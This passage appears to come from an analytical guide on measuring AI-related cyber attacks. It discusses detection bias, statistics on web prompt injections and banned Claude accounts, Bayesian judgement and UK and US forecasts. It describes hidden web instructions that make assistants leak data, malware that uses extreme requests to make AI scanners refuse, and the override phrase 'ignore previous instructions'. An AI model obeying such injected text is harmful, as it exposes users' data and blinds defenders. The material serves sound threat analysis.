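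Some attacks belong partly to both classes. According to Expel, attackers can use prompt injection to reach flaws in LangChain that let them run code on the server. How far the record of ordinary software applies depends on how the attacker would reach the flaw. If a request from the internet is enough, the record applies, and exploitation may begin within a day. If the attacker must first manipulate a model, the record helps in estimating the damage from a successful attack but is of very little use in predicting how often anyone will try.

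## Telling growth and preparation from better detection

An estimate based on past cases soon needs updating, because new figures on AI attacks appear every few weeks and most of them show an increase. Attackers may really be more active, or defenders may have begun to notice attacks they used to miss. The number of recorded cases depends on both:

Recorded cases = attacks × share of attacks detected + false alarms and tests

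Suppose attacks rise by 10 per cent while a security company improves its detection from 20 to 30 per cent of all attacks. Excluding false alarms and tests, its recorded cases rise by 65 per cent, mostly because it detects a larger share of attacks.

### Counts that rise without more attacks

New detection rules are the simplest cause of an apparent rise in attacks. Suppose a company finds 40 hidden instructions in customers' email in January, adds rules in February and then finds 70, an increase of 75 per cent. The company can run the new rules on the January email, and if they find 65 cases there, the real rise is about 8 per cent. This check requires the original email, so anyone who plans to publish a trend should keep the raw data as well as the alerts.

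Changing a definition has the same effect as adding a rule. The security company Check Point at first thought a coordinated team had built VoidLink, an advanced malware framework. Files the developer exposed by mistake showed that one person had built it with an AI coding tool. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) concludes that analysts should assume AI helped to develop malware even when they see no sign of it. If analysts applied that assumption to a chart of AI-assisted malware, the count would immediately include nearly all new malware.

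Fixed rules have a drawback too, because they can miss attackers' new methods. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), some recent malware contains extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that AI security scanners will refuse to examine the file. This is prompt injection by real criminals, but a search of web pages for "ignore previous instructions" would not find it. The best solution is to keep the old rules running to measure the trend and report what the new rules find as a separate series.

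Counts also rise when a company monitors more people or more activity, so a trend should use rates. Check Point measures how often employees risk leaking confidential data by typing it into AI tools. These are careless acts rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies. In early 2026 the average employee sent 69 prompts a month, and 3.2 per cent of prompts were high-risk. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) gives 78 prompts and 3.6 per cent. Risky prompts per employee therefore rose by 27 per cent, from about 2.2 to 2.8, and about half of that rise came from employees sending more prompts.

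The other half is a real rise in the rate, although Check Point Research calls the rate stable. The rate would double in a year if it kept growing by an eighth every two months, as it did from 3.2 to 3.6 per cent. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes a doubling over the past year, from 2 to 4 per cent. Even a rate can mislead if the company changes what it classifies as high-risk.

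Publicity makes people look harder for attacks, so an employee who had read Help Net Security's article on the web injection reports from Google and Forcepoint would be more likely to report a strange web page. Some readers may also plant an injection as a joke, which increases the number of injected pages without adding a real attacker. An analyst can compare the number of reports people send in with a count that doesn't depend on their attention, such as the results of an unchanged automatic scan for the same attack. If only the reports rise, publicity is the likely reason.

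The count also includes researchers' own tests, which become more common as interest grows. In November 2025 Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were using AI-enabled malware in active operations. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* notes that the same report featured PromptLock, the university's own prototype. A count of attackers' malware families based on that report would have to exclude at least that one. Analysts should exclude known tests from every period, not just the latest one, or the change in counting method will alter the trend.

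Publication dates can also create a false sequence. Check Point Research wrote in May 2026 that AI-run attacks had progressed from experimental use by states to use by criminals. Its account began with the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, followed by two criminal cases: a breach of nine Mexican government agencies that began in late December, and Bissa Scanner, a mass-exploitation platform that researchers described in April. But Bissa had been running since September 2025, two months before Anthropic's disclosure. Its operator may have added AI later, so we can't tell from these dates whether states or criminals ran such attacks first.

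Sorting cases by when they began avoids this error but makes recent months look quiet, because nobody has found the latest attacks yet. Discovery also depends on luck. Check Point Research says that every operation in its digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own security controls. Known cases could therefore increase because more attackers were careless, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

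### Google's 32 per cent rise

Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections in archived web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. It repeated its scan on several versions of the archive, so new detection rules are unlikely to explain the increase, provided that Gemini and the human reviewers judged each version in the same way.

Searching complete old snapshots is much better than tracing today's cases backwards, because tracing leaves out pages that had an injection a year ago and have since lost it. When Khodayari and colleagues traced their cases, about two-thirds of the archived pages already had an injection a year earlier. This does not mean that injections grew by half in a year. If the web always has 100 such pages, and 35 of them disappear each year while 35 new ones take their place, tracing back will find that 65 per cent of today's pages had an injection a year earlier,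 even though the total has not grown.

The main problem with Google's figure is that Google gives no absolute counts. For two independent counts, *a* and then *b*, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the ratio is:

(b ÷ a) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

| November | February | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | 1.32 | 0.91 to 1.91 |
| 150 | 198 | 1.32 | 1.07 to 1.63 |
| 5,000 | 6,600 | 1.32 | 1.27 to 1.37 |

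With 50 cases in November, an observed 32 per cent rise is compatible with anything from a small fall to a near doubling. Google would have needed about 88 cases that month for the confidence interval to rule out the possibility of no change.

Google's malicious cases probably numbered in the tens or hundreds, not the thousands, so the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last. This is a rough guess based on Khodayari and colleagues' collection, which had at most 151 pages with clearly dangerous requests. Google used different phrases and may have defined malicious differently.

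Even that row's interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that cases are independent, and people copy templates. If each template appears on ten pages on average, 5,000 pages represent only about 500 separate decisions to plant an injection, and the interval in the last row widens to between 1.18 and 1.48. The interval in the first row widens to between 0.4 and 4.2, although the formula is unreliable for so few cases. A single site owner who pasted one hostile line into 16 pages could produce the whole rise from 50 to 66.

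The archive also varies in size, from 2 to 3 billion pages per snapshot. Google does not say whether it compared counts or rates. If it compared counts, an archive that grew from 2.2 to 2.9 billion pages would explain the entire increase, while one that shrank would mean the true rise was larger than 32 per cent.

Google could settle much of this by publishing the counts for each snapshot, along with those for jokes, self-promotion and notices that tell AI crawlers to stay away. If these harmless categories also grew by about a third, the rise would reflect site owners writing more instructions for AI readers in general. Google may well be right that the rise shows growing interest in attacks. But growth of 32 per cent every three months would mean a threefold increase in a year, and a ratio of unknown counts is a poor basis for that forecast.

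### Anthropic's banned accounts

Chance is a much smaller problem in Anthropic's study of malicious users. Guru and colleagues started with accounts Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber misuse rules. Automated safeguards had found some and investigators had found others. The team kept only the 832 accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

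For each account, the team summarised what the user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. It also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second.

If each half contained 416 accounts, the margin of error on that rise of 22.6 percentage points would be about 6.6 points either way, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. But the margin doesn't account for any change in the kinds of people Anthropic was catching between the two halves.

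Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk attackers throughout the year:

- In the first half, the company catches and documents 20 per cent of the low-risk group and 10 per cent of the higher-risk group. That gives 200 and 100 accounts, so 33 per cent are higher-risk.
- In the second half, better detection raises the figure for the higher-risk group to 25 per cent. That gives 200 and 250 accounts, so 56 per cent are higher-risk.

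This reproduces Anthropic's result almost exactly with no new attackers. If each group had shrunk to 500 people in the second half, the company would have documented 100 and 125 accounts, and the share would still have been 56 per cent. The mix of accounts in a selected group therefore doesn't indicate how many attackers there are.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. It could have done so in two ways, because the risk score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers. Unless the company scored both halves with the same classifier versions, a better classifier could both find more dangerous users and give the same behaviour a higher score.

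The study has some evidence of a real change in behaviour. Requests for help with listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9 per cent, and requests connected with automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent. Both kinds of request usually mean the attacker is already inside a network. Malware and tool development fell by 12 per cent, and phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. A shift towards Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because its users were no riskier than users of the ordinary chatbot.

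Other results suggest less change. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. If many accounts scored near the boundary between low and medium risk, a small shift in scores could have moved many of them across it. The changes in technique also come from the same selected accounts, so better detection could also explain them.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that more actors are using AI for cyber operations. Guru and colleagues give neither the number of accounts in each half nor the total number of bans. Even those figures would count accounts, not people. In May 2026, Google described a China-linked group that had tried to use a script to register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. If such scripts became popular, bans could multiply while the number of attackers stayed the same.

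The next edition of the study will be even harder to compare with this one. Anthropic has since changed its classifiers to look for the behaviour the study linked to high risk, so it will probably catch more high-risk users whether or not there are more of them. To measure the trend, the company could run its current classifiers on a random sample of stored activity from each period and report the results per million users.

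### How far signs of preparation predict use

Both trends describe attacks and attempts that have already happened. Signs of preparation can give an earlier warning, but some are followed by an attack far more often than others.

Probing is usually the form of preparation closest in time to an attack, particularly when anyone on the internet can reach the target. Attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, a toolkit for running AI models, within 12 hours of the public advisory, according to Check Point Research. No proof of concept was public at the time. With such flaws, the first attack may follow the first probe almost immediately.

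Probing is much weaker evidence of the risk to one organisation. Bissa Scanner examined millions of web addresses and had just over 900 confirmed compromises, fewer than one per 1,000 addresses. It targeted ordinary web applications and collected passwords and keys from them, including keys for AI services. Security companies and researchers also scan the internet, so an analyst should find out who is behind a probe before counting it as preparation.

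Test payloads are good evidence of intent, but many never get past testing. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini to write part of its code. A single account had submitted many slightly different versions to VirusTotal, possibly to see whether antivirus products detected them. Google thought one person or a small group was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. In May it listed HONESTCUE again but mentioned no victims.

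The two descriptions of HONESTCUE also differ. In February, Google contrasted it with malware that rewrites itself, and in May said that HONESTCUE used Gemini to modify itself. A reader could mistake the change for progress by the attacker, but Google may have confused two programs.

Preparation for a specific operation is a stronger warning. Google reported in May that several criminal groups had planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google believes that an AI model helped them find it. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack before it began. If no attack follows, the case should not count as a false alarm, because counting such cases that way would make the signs that defenders act on most successfully look like the worst predictors.

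Attackers also reuse published code, especially if it works without much adaptation. In its February report, for example, Google said the Chinese group APT31 had told Gemini it was a researcher trying out HexStrike, the open-source testing framework, while asking about test results for specific American targets. By May, Google had seen a suspected Chinese group use HexStrike and a similar tool against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not say whether the group gained access.

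By contrast, Google scanned the web and found no significant use of the published prompts for stealing data through an AI assistant. These prompts are harder to adapt and to turn into money than HexStrike, which fits into work that intruders already do.

Interest alone is weaker evidence than a trial. Check Point Research found criminals discussing RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source framework that turns Claude Code into an agent for finding and exploiting flaws. Check Point inferred that attackers were probably developing and testing similar systems in private. The inference is plausible, but people on forums share far more tools than they use.

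Advertisements are similarly unreliable. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described growing interest in AI tools made for crime. Three months later, Google had seen a tool advertised for creating autonomous agents but had found no evidence that anyone had used such capabilities in an attack.

A service that keeps developing after exposure deserves more attention. EvilTokens sells phishing pages with an AI system that reads up to 5,000 stolen emails and drafts fraudulent payment requests in the victim's style. Check Point Research says the EvilTokens operators added AI features faster after another security company exposed the service. They would be unlikely to do so without paying customers, although Check Point does not report the number of victims.

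Falling cost is the least specific sign that an attack will grow. RAPTOR's developers found that leading commercial models could write exploit code for about $0.03 per vulnerability, but this was only the price of code that compiles, not a whole attack. Google expects web injections to increase partly because AI agents make attacks cheaper. But agents make older methods cheaper too, so we can't tell from cost alone which attack will grow.

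### Criminal AI models that did not catch on

AI models that criminals built or hosted themselves showed several of these signs but had not spread widely by early 2026. Criminals had reason to want them, since commercial providers refuse some requests and ban accounts. Check Point Research found forum users installing models without safety restrictions and discussing budgets of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of three to 12 months. Sellers had also been offering "dark LLMs", chatbots marketed for crime.

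Check Point Research says that these services largely failed to deliver what they promised. One seller of attack tools called a locally run model "more of a burden than something productive". Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, custom-built AI, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

The advertisements reflected real demand for unrestricted AI, but not how most criminals would get it. Most found it easier to misuse a commercial model than to build their own, which would have been worse. A company that had prepared for custom criminal models would have done better to protect its own commercial AI service keys, which Bissa's operator was collecting.

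This conclusion applies mainly to criminals who talk on forums. Check Point Research notes that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces there. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that a group allegedly linked to China was suspected of running freely downloadable models inside its victims' cloud systems. The group needed neither a custom model nor its own hardware, so self-hosting may still spread among skilled attackers without the products that criminals advertised.

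## Combining the evidence and stating the judgement

If an analyst searches every suitable source for an attack and finds only demonstrations, with no victims or attempts, that result is still evidence. Its strength depends on how many systems were under observation and on the detection probability, which is the chance that an attack would have appeared in the records if it had happened.

### Finding nothing

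Suppose a security company watches *n* independent systems for a year and sees no case of a particular attack. If the attack hits a share *p* of all such systems, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a check of 10,000 systems finds no cases, the rule of three gives 0.03 per cent as the highest prevalence reasonably compatible with that result. The true figure may be far lower.

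The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed every attack. If it would have noticed only a share *d* of attacks, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). If *d* is 5 per cent, the bound for 10,000 systems rises to 0.6 per cent, the same as for 500 systems with perfect detection.

The company can estimate *d* by planting harmless test attacks. If its product records two of 40 attacks, *d* is about 5 per cent, but with so few tests the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 17 per cent. The upper bound on prevalence could then be from 0.18 to 5 per cent.

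Whether the systems are independent matters just as much. If the 10,000 systems belong to 50 companies, and an attacker who gets into one system at a company gets into all of them, *n* is closer to 50 and the bound is 6 per cent even with perfect detection. With a detection probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives 120 per cent, so it doesn't rule out any rate.

Shared blind spots cause a similar problem. A figure of 5 per cent may mean that the product catches one attack in 20, or that there is a one-in-20 chance that it can recognise the attack at all. In the second case, the company would probably find nothing even if attackers had hit every system it watches.

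Sophos has over 625,000 customer organisations and confirmed no intrusion run by an AI agent in its cases for the year to June 2026. The rule of three (3 divided by 625,000) gives an upper bound of about one organisation in 208,000, but this is too low, probably by a lot. The cases came from Sophos' monitoring service, which covers only some of those customers, and Sophos considers the use of AI hard to see in telemetry.

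For training-data poisoning, the rule gives no useful bound. Only a few developers train the largest models, so *n* is small. They collect much of the same public web, so their risks are not independent. Successful poisoning is also hard to recognise, so *d* is small too. There are no publicly known cases for these models, but a search that finds none barely changes an analyst's opinion. By contrast, a month without probes on a large network of Langflow decoys would be good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for Langflow servers to attack.

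### Updating a starting estimate

The rule of three does not account for what the analyst knew before the search. Bayes' theorem combines that knowledge with the new evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the search, and ends with a posterior, the probability after it.

Take the hypothesis that attackers exploit a certain attack at scale, and suppose that comparable past attacks suggest a prior of 5 per cent. Let *s* be the chance that somebody would have noticed exploitation on that scale and reported it. If no such report exists:

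Posterior = prior × (1 − s) ÷ [prior × (1 − s) + (1 − prior)]

- If *s* is 30 per cent, the posterior is 0.035 ÷ 0.985, or about 3.6 per cent.
- If *s* is 95 per cent, it is 0.0025 ÷ 0.9525, or about 0.3 per cent.

The same silence reduces the probability by less than a third in one case and by about 95 per cent in the other.

The chance of noticing widespread exploitation is usually much higher than the chance of noticing a single attack. If each of 100 victims had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be 99.4 per cent. An analyst who sets *s* at only 30 per cent therefore needs a reason, for example that few companies keep the prompts that would reveal an attack on an assistant.

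The posterior also depends on the prior. With *s* at 30 per cent, starting from a prior of 20 per cent instead of 5 gives a posterior of 15 per cent. Two competent analysts could differ by a factor of four while agreeing on all the evidence, so a published judgement should include the prior.

Analysts can also easily count the same absence of evidence more than once. If 12 months pass without a detection, an analyst might apply the 30 per cent figure once a month and arrive at a posterior below 0.1 per cent. That would be right if each month gave an independent chance of detection. But if the sensors have the same blind spot all year, the later months add almost no evidence.

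### Counting one report three times

The same arithmetic works for positive reports, and is simpler with odds. A prior of 5 per cent equals odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a security company reports that an attack is widespread, and that such a report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The analyst multiplies the odds by ten, which gives 10 to 19, or a probability of 34 per cent.

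Two news sites then repeat the report. Their articles would have appeared whether the company was right or wrong, so the correct factor for each is one, and the probability should stay at 34 per cent. If the analyst instead multiplied by ten for each article, the odds would become 1,000 to 19, a probability of 98 per cent.

Some accounts overlap only partly. A government agency might examine the same stolen files as the company and add records from one victim. If those records are three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability rises to 61 per cent. Grading the source and the claim helps analysts choose a factor like this one, but no table converts a grade such as B2 into a number.

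Joint statements need the same care. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk within months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarises the statement, which also describes AI as already making intrusions more efficient. The five governments that signed it share intelligence and may all be relying on the same few cases. Unless they publish those cases, an outside analyst should count the statement, and any British assessment that makes the same point, as one source.

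### Competing hypotheses

Many analysts prefer a table to a formula. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, then checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, because it cannot help choose between them, and then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Counting the evidence in favour would be misleading, since the same facts often fit several explanations.

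Here is a small version for one attack class, data theft through instructions hidden on public web pages.

| Evidence | Unused | Used rarely | Used widely but unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers have shown that it works | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Khodayari and colleagues found 13 prompts that ask for data | Fits only if all 13 are jokes or tests | Fits | Fits |
| Neither web scan found a sophisticated attempt | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly, unless skilled attackers avoid known phrases |
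| Neither web scan identified a victim | Fits | Fits | Fits, because a scan cannot show victims |
| Models seldom obeyed injections from real pages | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly, unless attackers test their prompts first |
| Thieves have easier ways to steal data | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

The first and fourth rows no longer count, although they are the two facts most likely to appear in a news story. "Unused" remains possible only if none of the 13 prompts was serious. "Used rarely" fits all the evidence, partly because it could mean anything from two attempts to several hundred.

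"Used widely but unseen" is harder to reject than it should be, because any lack of evidence is consistent with it. The analyst has to ask how the attack would stay unseen. Evading both web scans is possible, but it would take more care than the people who wrote the known prompts have shown. The analyst cannot get a probability from the table alone, and still needs an estimate of how likely discovery would be.

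Experiments give little reason to think that the method improves judgement. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

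Simple statistics helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then combined the judgements of several analysts. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. If an analyst gives the three hypotheses in the table 10, 70 and 40 per cent, the total is 120 per cent, and dividing each figure by 1.2 is a crude correction. Combining judgements works best if colleagues write down their figures before discussing them.

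These were small studies with artificial problems, so they do not show that the method is useless in practice. A table like this one helps a colleague see where the reasoning is weak, but it is not a reason to trust the conclusion more.

### Words for probability and confidence

Official analysts usually express probability with words from a fixed scale. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the scale for the intelligence agencies. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who is responsible for analytical standards across government, publishes a "probability yardstick".

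| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

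The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 22 per cent has to choose between the range above and the range below. The American ranges meet, but "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent, which is wide for someone setting a budget. A British "realistic possibility" is close to an even chance, although many readers would take it to mean a remote one.

Readers often miss these definitions even when a report includes them. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested the American scale on 924 people. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 per cent of the time without the numbers and 66 per cent of the time with the range in brackets beside the word. A table that readers had to open separately helped little, so the range belongs in the sentence.

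Confidence is separate from the probability that a claim is true, and describes how good the basis for that probability estimate is. Analysts in both countries usually rate confidence as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of the sources, how far those sources agree and how much of the reasoning depends on assumptions.

Suppose an analyst estimates a 4 per cent chance that each of two attacks is being exploited at scale. A large network of decoys would almost certainly have recorded widespread use of the first, but hardly anyone has a way to detect use of the second. The analyst should have high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second, because a single well-documented case could raise the second to 40 per cent.

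Directive 203 bars American analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. This is because a hurried reader of a phrase like "we have high confidence that the attack is unlikely" may remember only "high".

### The British assessment

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three assessments of how AI affects the cyber threat. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared in November 2026 alongside the NCSC's annual review and looks ahead to 2028.

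The NCSC's main forecast is that financially motivated hackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware against Britain's power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. On the PHIA scale, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent.

The forecast's wording changed almost immediately. The trade association techUK wrote in its *NCSC Annual Review* that such malware "will likely be used", which means 55 to 75 per cent on the same scale. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), gives no probability: "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ITPro, in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), wrote of repeated attacks, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states,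 whereas the malware forecast was about criminals.

The agency made a similar forecast earlier in the year. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the agency's view that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. This probability is not comparable with the later "highly likely", which is about malware in ransomware attacks, so the difference in wording is not evidence that the agency became more worried.

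The forecast will also be hard to check in 2028 unless the agency defines "AI-powered". If the term covers malware partly written by a chatbot, the forecast may already have come true without anyone being able to prove it. If it covers only malware that queries a model during the attack, far fewer cases would qualify, but investigators could identify them.

### How the earlier forecasts have fared

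| Forecast | Published | Probability given | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Nobody can separate AI's effect |
| AI will improve existing techniques, not create new ones | January 2024 | None stated | Correct, as far as anyone has seen |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | The known cases came later |
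| Attackers will exploit AI systems as a way in | May 2025 | Almost certain | Correct, but very broad |
| Skilled attackers will use AI automation to avoid detection and work at scale by 2027 | May 2025 | Highly likely | Correct in several cases |
| Attackers will fully automate advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Open, with growing evidence |

The forecast about volume is the hardest to check, although it looks the easiest. ITPro reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were "nationally significant". In the previous year, according to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, 204 of 429 incidents were nationally significant. The number of incidents therefore fell by 21 per cent and the number of significant ones by 61 per cent.

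The 61 per cent fall is not enough to conclude that the threat shrank. In April 2026, more than halfway through that reporting year, the agency's head, Richard Horne, called the number of significant incidents "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. That is hard to reconcile with so large a fall. One possible explanation is that the agency changed how it classifies incidents. The totals also do not distinguish attacks that used AI from those that did not.

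In 2024 the NCSC proposed that rises in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor indicator because attacks can increase for many other reasons, and criminals who use AI to replace manual work may carry out the same number of attacks as before.

The forecast that AI would mostly improve existing techniques has been more accurate. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use that the agency observed in real attacks during the latest year enabled a new class of attack. The agency is assessing its own forecast, and it can only count the AI use it noticed. But Sophos, which has different customers and data, also saw much more evidence of faster attacks than of new kinds.

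The 2024 assessment was too cautious in some details. It predicted that AI would give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate, a state-sponsored group had handed much of that work to Claude before the two years were over. To its credit, the agency had said it was assuming no significant breakthrough in AI and that readers should keep this assumption under review.

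The forecast about AI systems as an entry point for attackers was almost certain to come true because it covered direct and indirect prompt injection, software flaws and supply-chain attacks together. Attacks on Langflow servers are enough to make it correct, even if nobody ever steals a document through a hidden instruction, so an analyst interested in prompt injection learns very little from it.

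The agency judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. "Unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance that such attacks would occur. Google's discovery of exploit_agent in November 2026 is close to a counterexample, but the system worked from published patches, which is not especially advanced. In the Hugging Face incident the models acted without direction, but no attacker was behind them. Whether the forecast has failed therefore depends on what "advanced" means and whether an incident with no attacker counts as an attack.

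The NCSC has since changed its tone. In December 2026, a month after the latest assessment, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A step change in capability is a good reason to raise the prior for automated attacks and to check the forecasts to 2028 sooner than planned, although it is not evidence of use.

Six forecasts are too few to show whether the NCSC's probabilities are accurate. On its scale, 16 to 18 of every 20 "highly likely" forecasts should come true, so testing this would take dozens of forecasts that can be checked. Many of the NCSC's forecasts are not useful tests because they could hardly turn out wrong. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", and one of them is that insufficient cyber security will give attackers more opportunity. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment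 gives confidence ratings for its judgements, so readers cannot tell which rest on secret evidence of real attacks and which on general reasoning.

### A model judgement

A judgement about data theft through hidden instructions on web pages can avoid most of these problems. The reference class for this attack is too small to support a prior as low as 5 per cent. The more cautious prior of 20 per cent, combined with a 30 per cent chance that somebody would have noticed exploitation at scale, gives a 15 per cent probability that it is happening, which is "highly unlikely" on the British scale.

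| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | By December 2026, at least three unrelated actors had used instructions hidden on public web pages to steal data from at least 100 unrelated users of AI assistants, with new victims in more than one quarter. |
| Probability | Highly unlikely (10 to 20 per cent). |
| Confidence | Low. The chance of noticing such thefts is a guess, and AI providers have published no systematic search for them. |
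| Main evidence | Two scans of archived web pages found few prompts that ask for data, all of them crude. Models obeyed injections from real pages in at most 3.9 per cent of trials, depending on the format. Both scans searched for known phrases and could not have identified victims. |
| What would raise the probability | An AI provider or incident responder confirms thefts by two unrelated actors, or a scan that does not rely on known phrases finds the same working prompt on many unrelated sites. |
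| What would lower it | An AI provider searches a random sample of a million sessions in which an assistant read web pages, finds no theft, and shows with planted tests that it would have caught half of them. The upper bound would then be six thefts per million sessions. |
| Review date | 31 March 2027, or as soon as any of these events occurs. |

The threshold of 100 victims is arbitrary, but it has to stay the same until the review.

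## Setting priorities

Even when an analyst judges that data theft through hidden instructions is highly unlikely to be happening at scale, how an organisation should respond depends on what its systems can reach, what a theft would cost it and what a defence would cost. One company can reasonably ignore the attack for now, while another should redesign an AI agent because of it. For software flaws with a CVE number, the US government has a public rule that uses evidence of exploitation to set a deadline for fixing them. Most other attacks on AI systems have no such rule, so each organisation has to weigh these factors itself.

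### Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which US federal civilian agencies must follow when they install security updates. It replaced a 2021 directive that, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), gave agencies 14 days to fix recent flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones. In *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA argues that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks, so agencies should fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest.

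The deadline depends on four questions:

- **Exposure:** Can untrusted outsiders reach the system over a public network?
- **Known exploitation:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Automatability:** Can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of the four answers.

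| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

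"Check" means forensic triage, in which the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

Known exploitation always shortens the deadline or adds a check, but it is not the only factor. Half of the combinations for flaws in the KEV catalogue still allow 14 days, while a flaw with no known exploitation gets three days if it is exposed and automatable and gives total control. The table also allows 14 days for a KEV flaw with total control if the system is not exposed and the attack is not automatable, although Tenable's summary says that every such flaw requires a fix and a check within three days.

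The rule allows long deadlines for some flaws so that agencies can meet the short deadlines for others. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the rule at one large agency, only 1 per cent of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. Even 1 per cent may be hard to fix within three days. Tenable also cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

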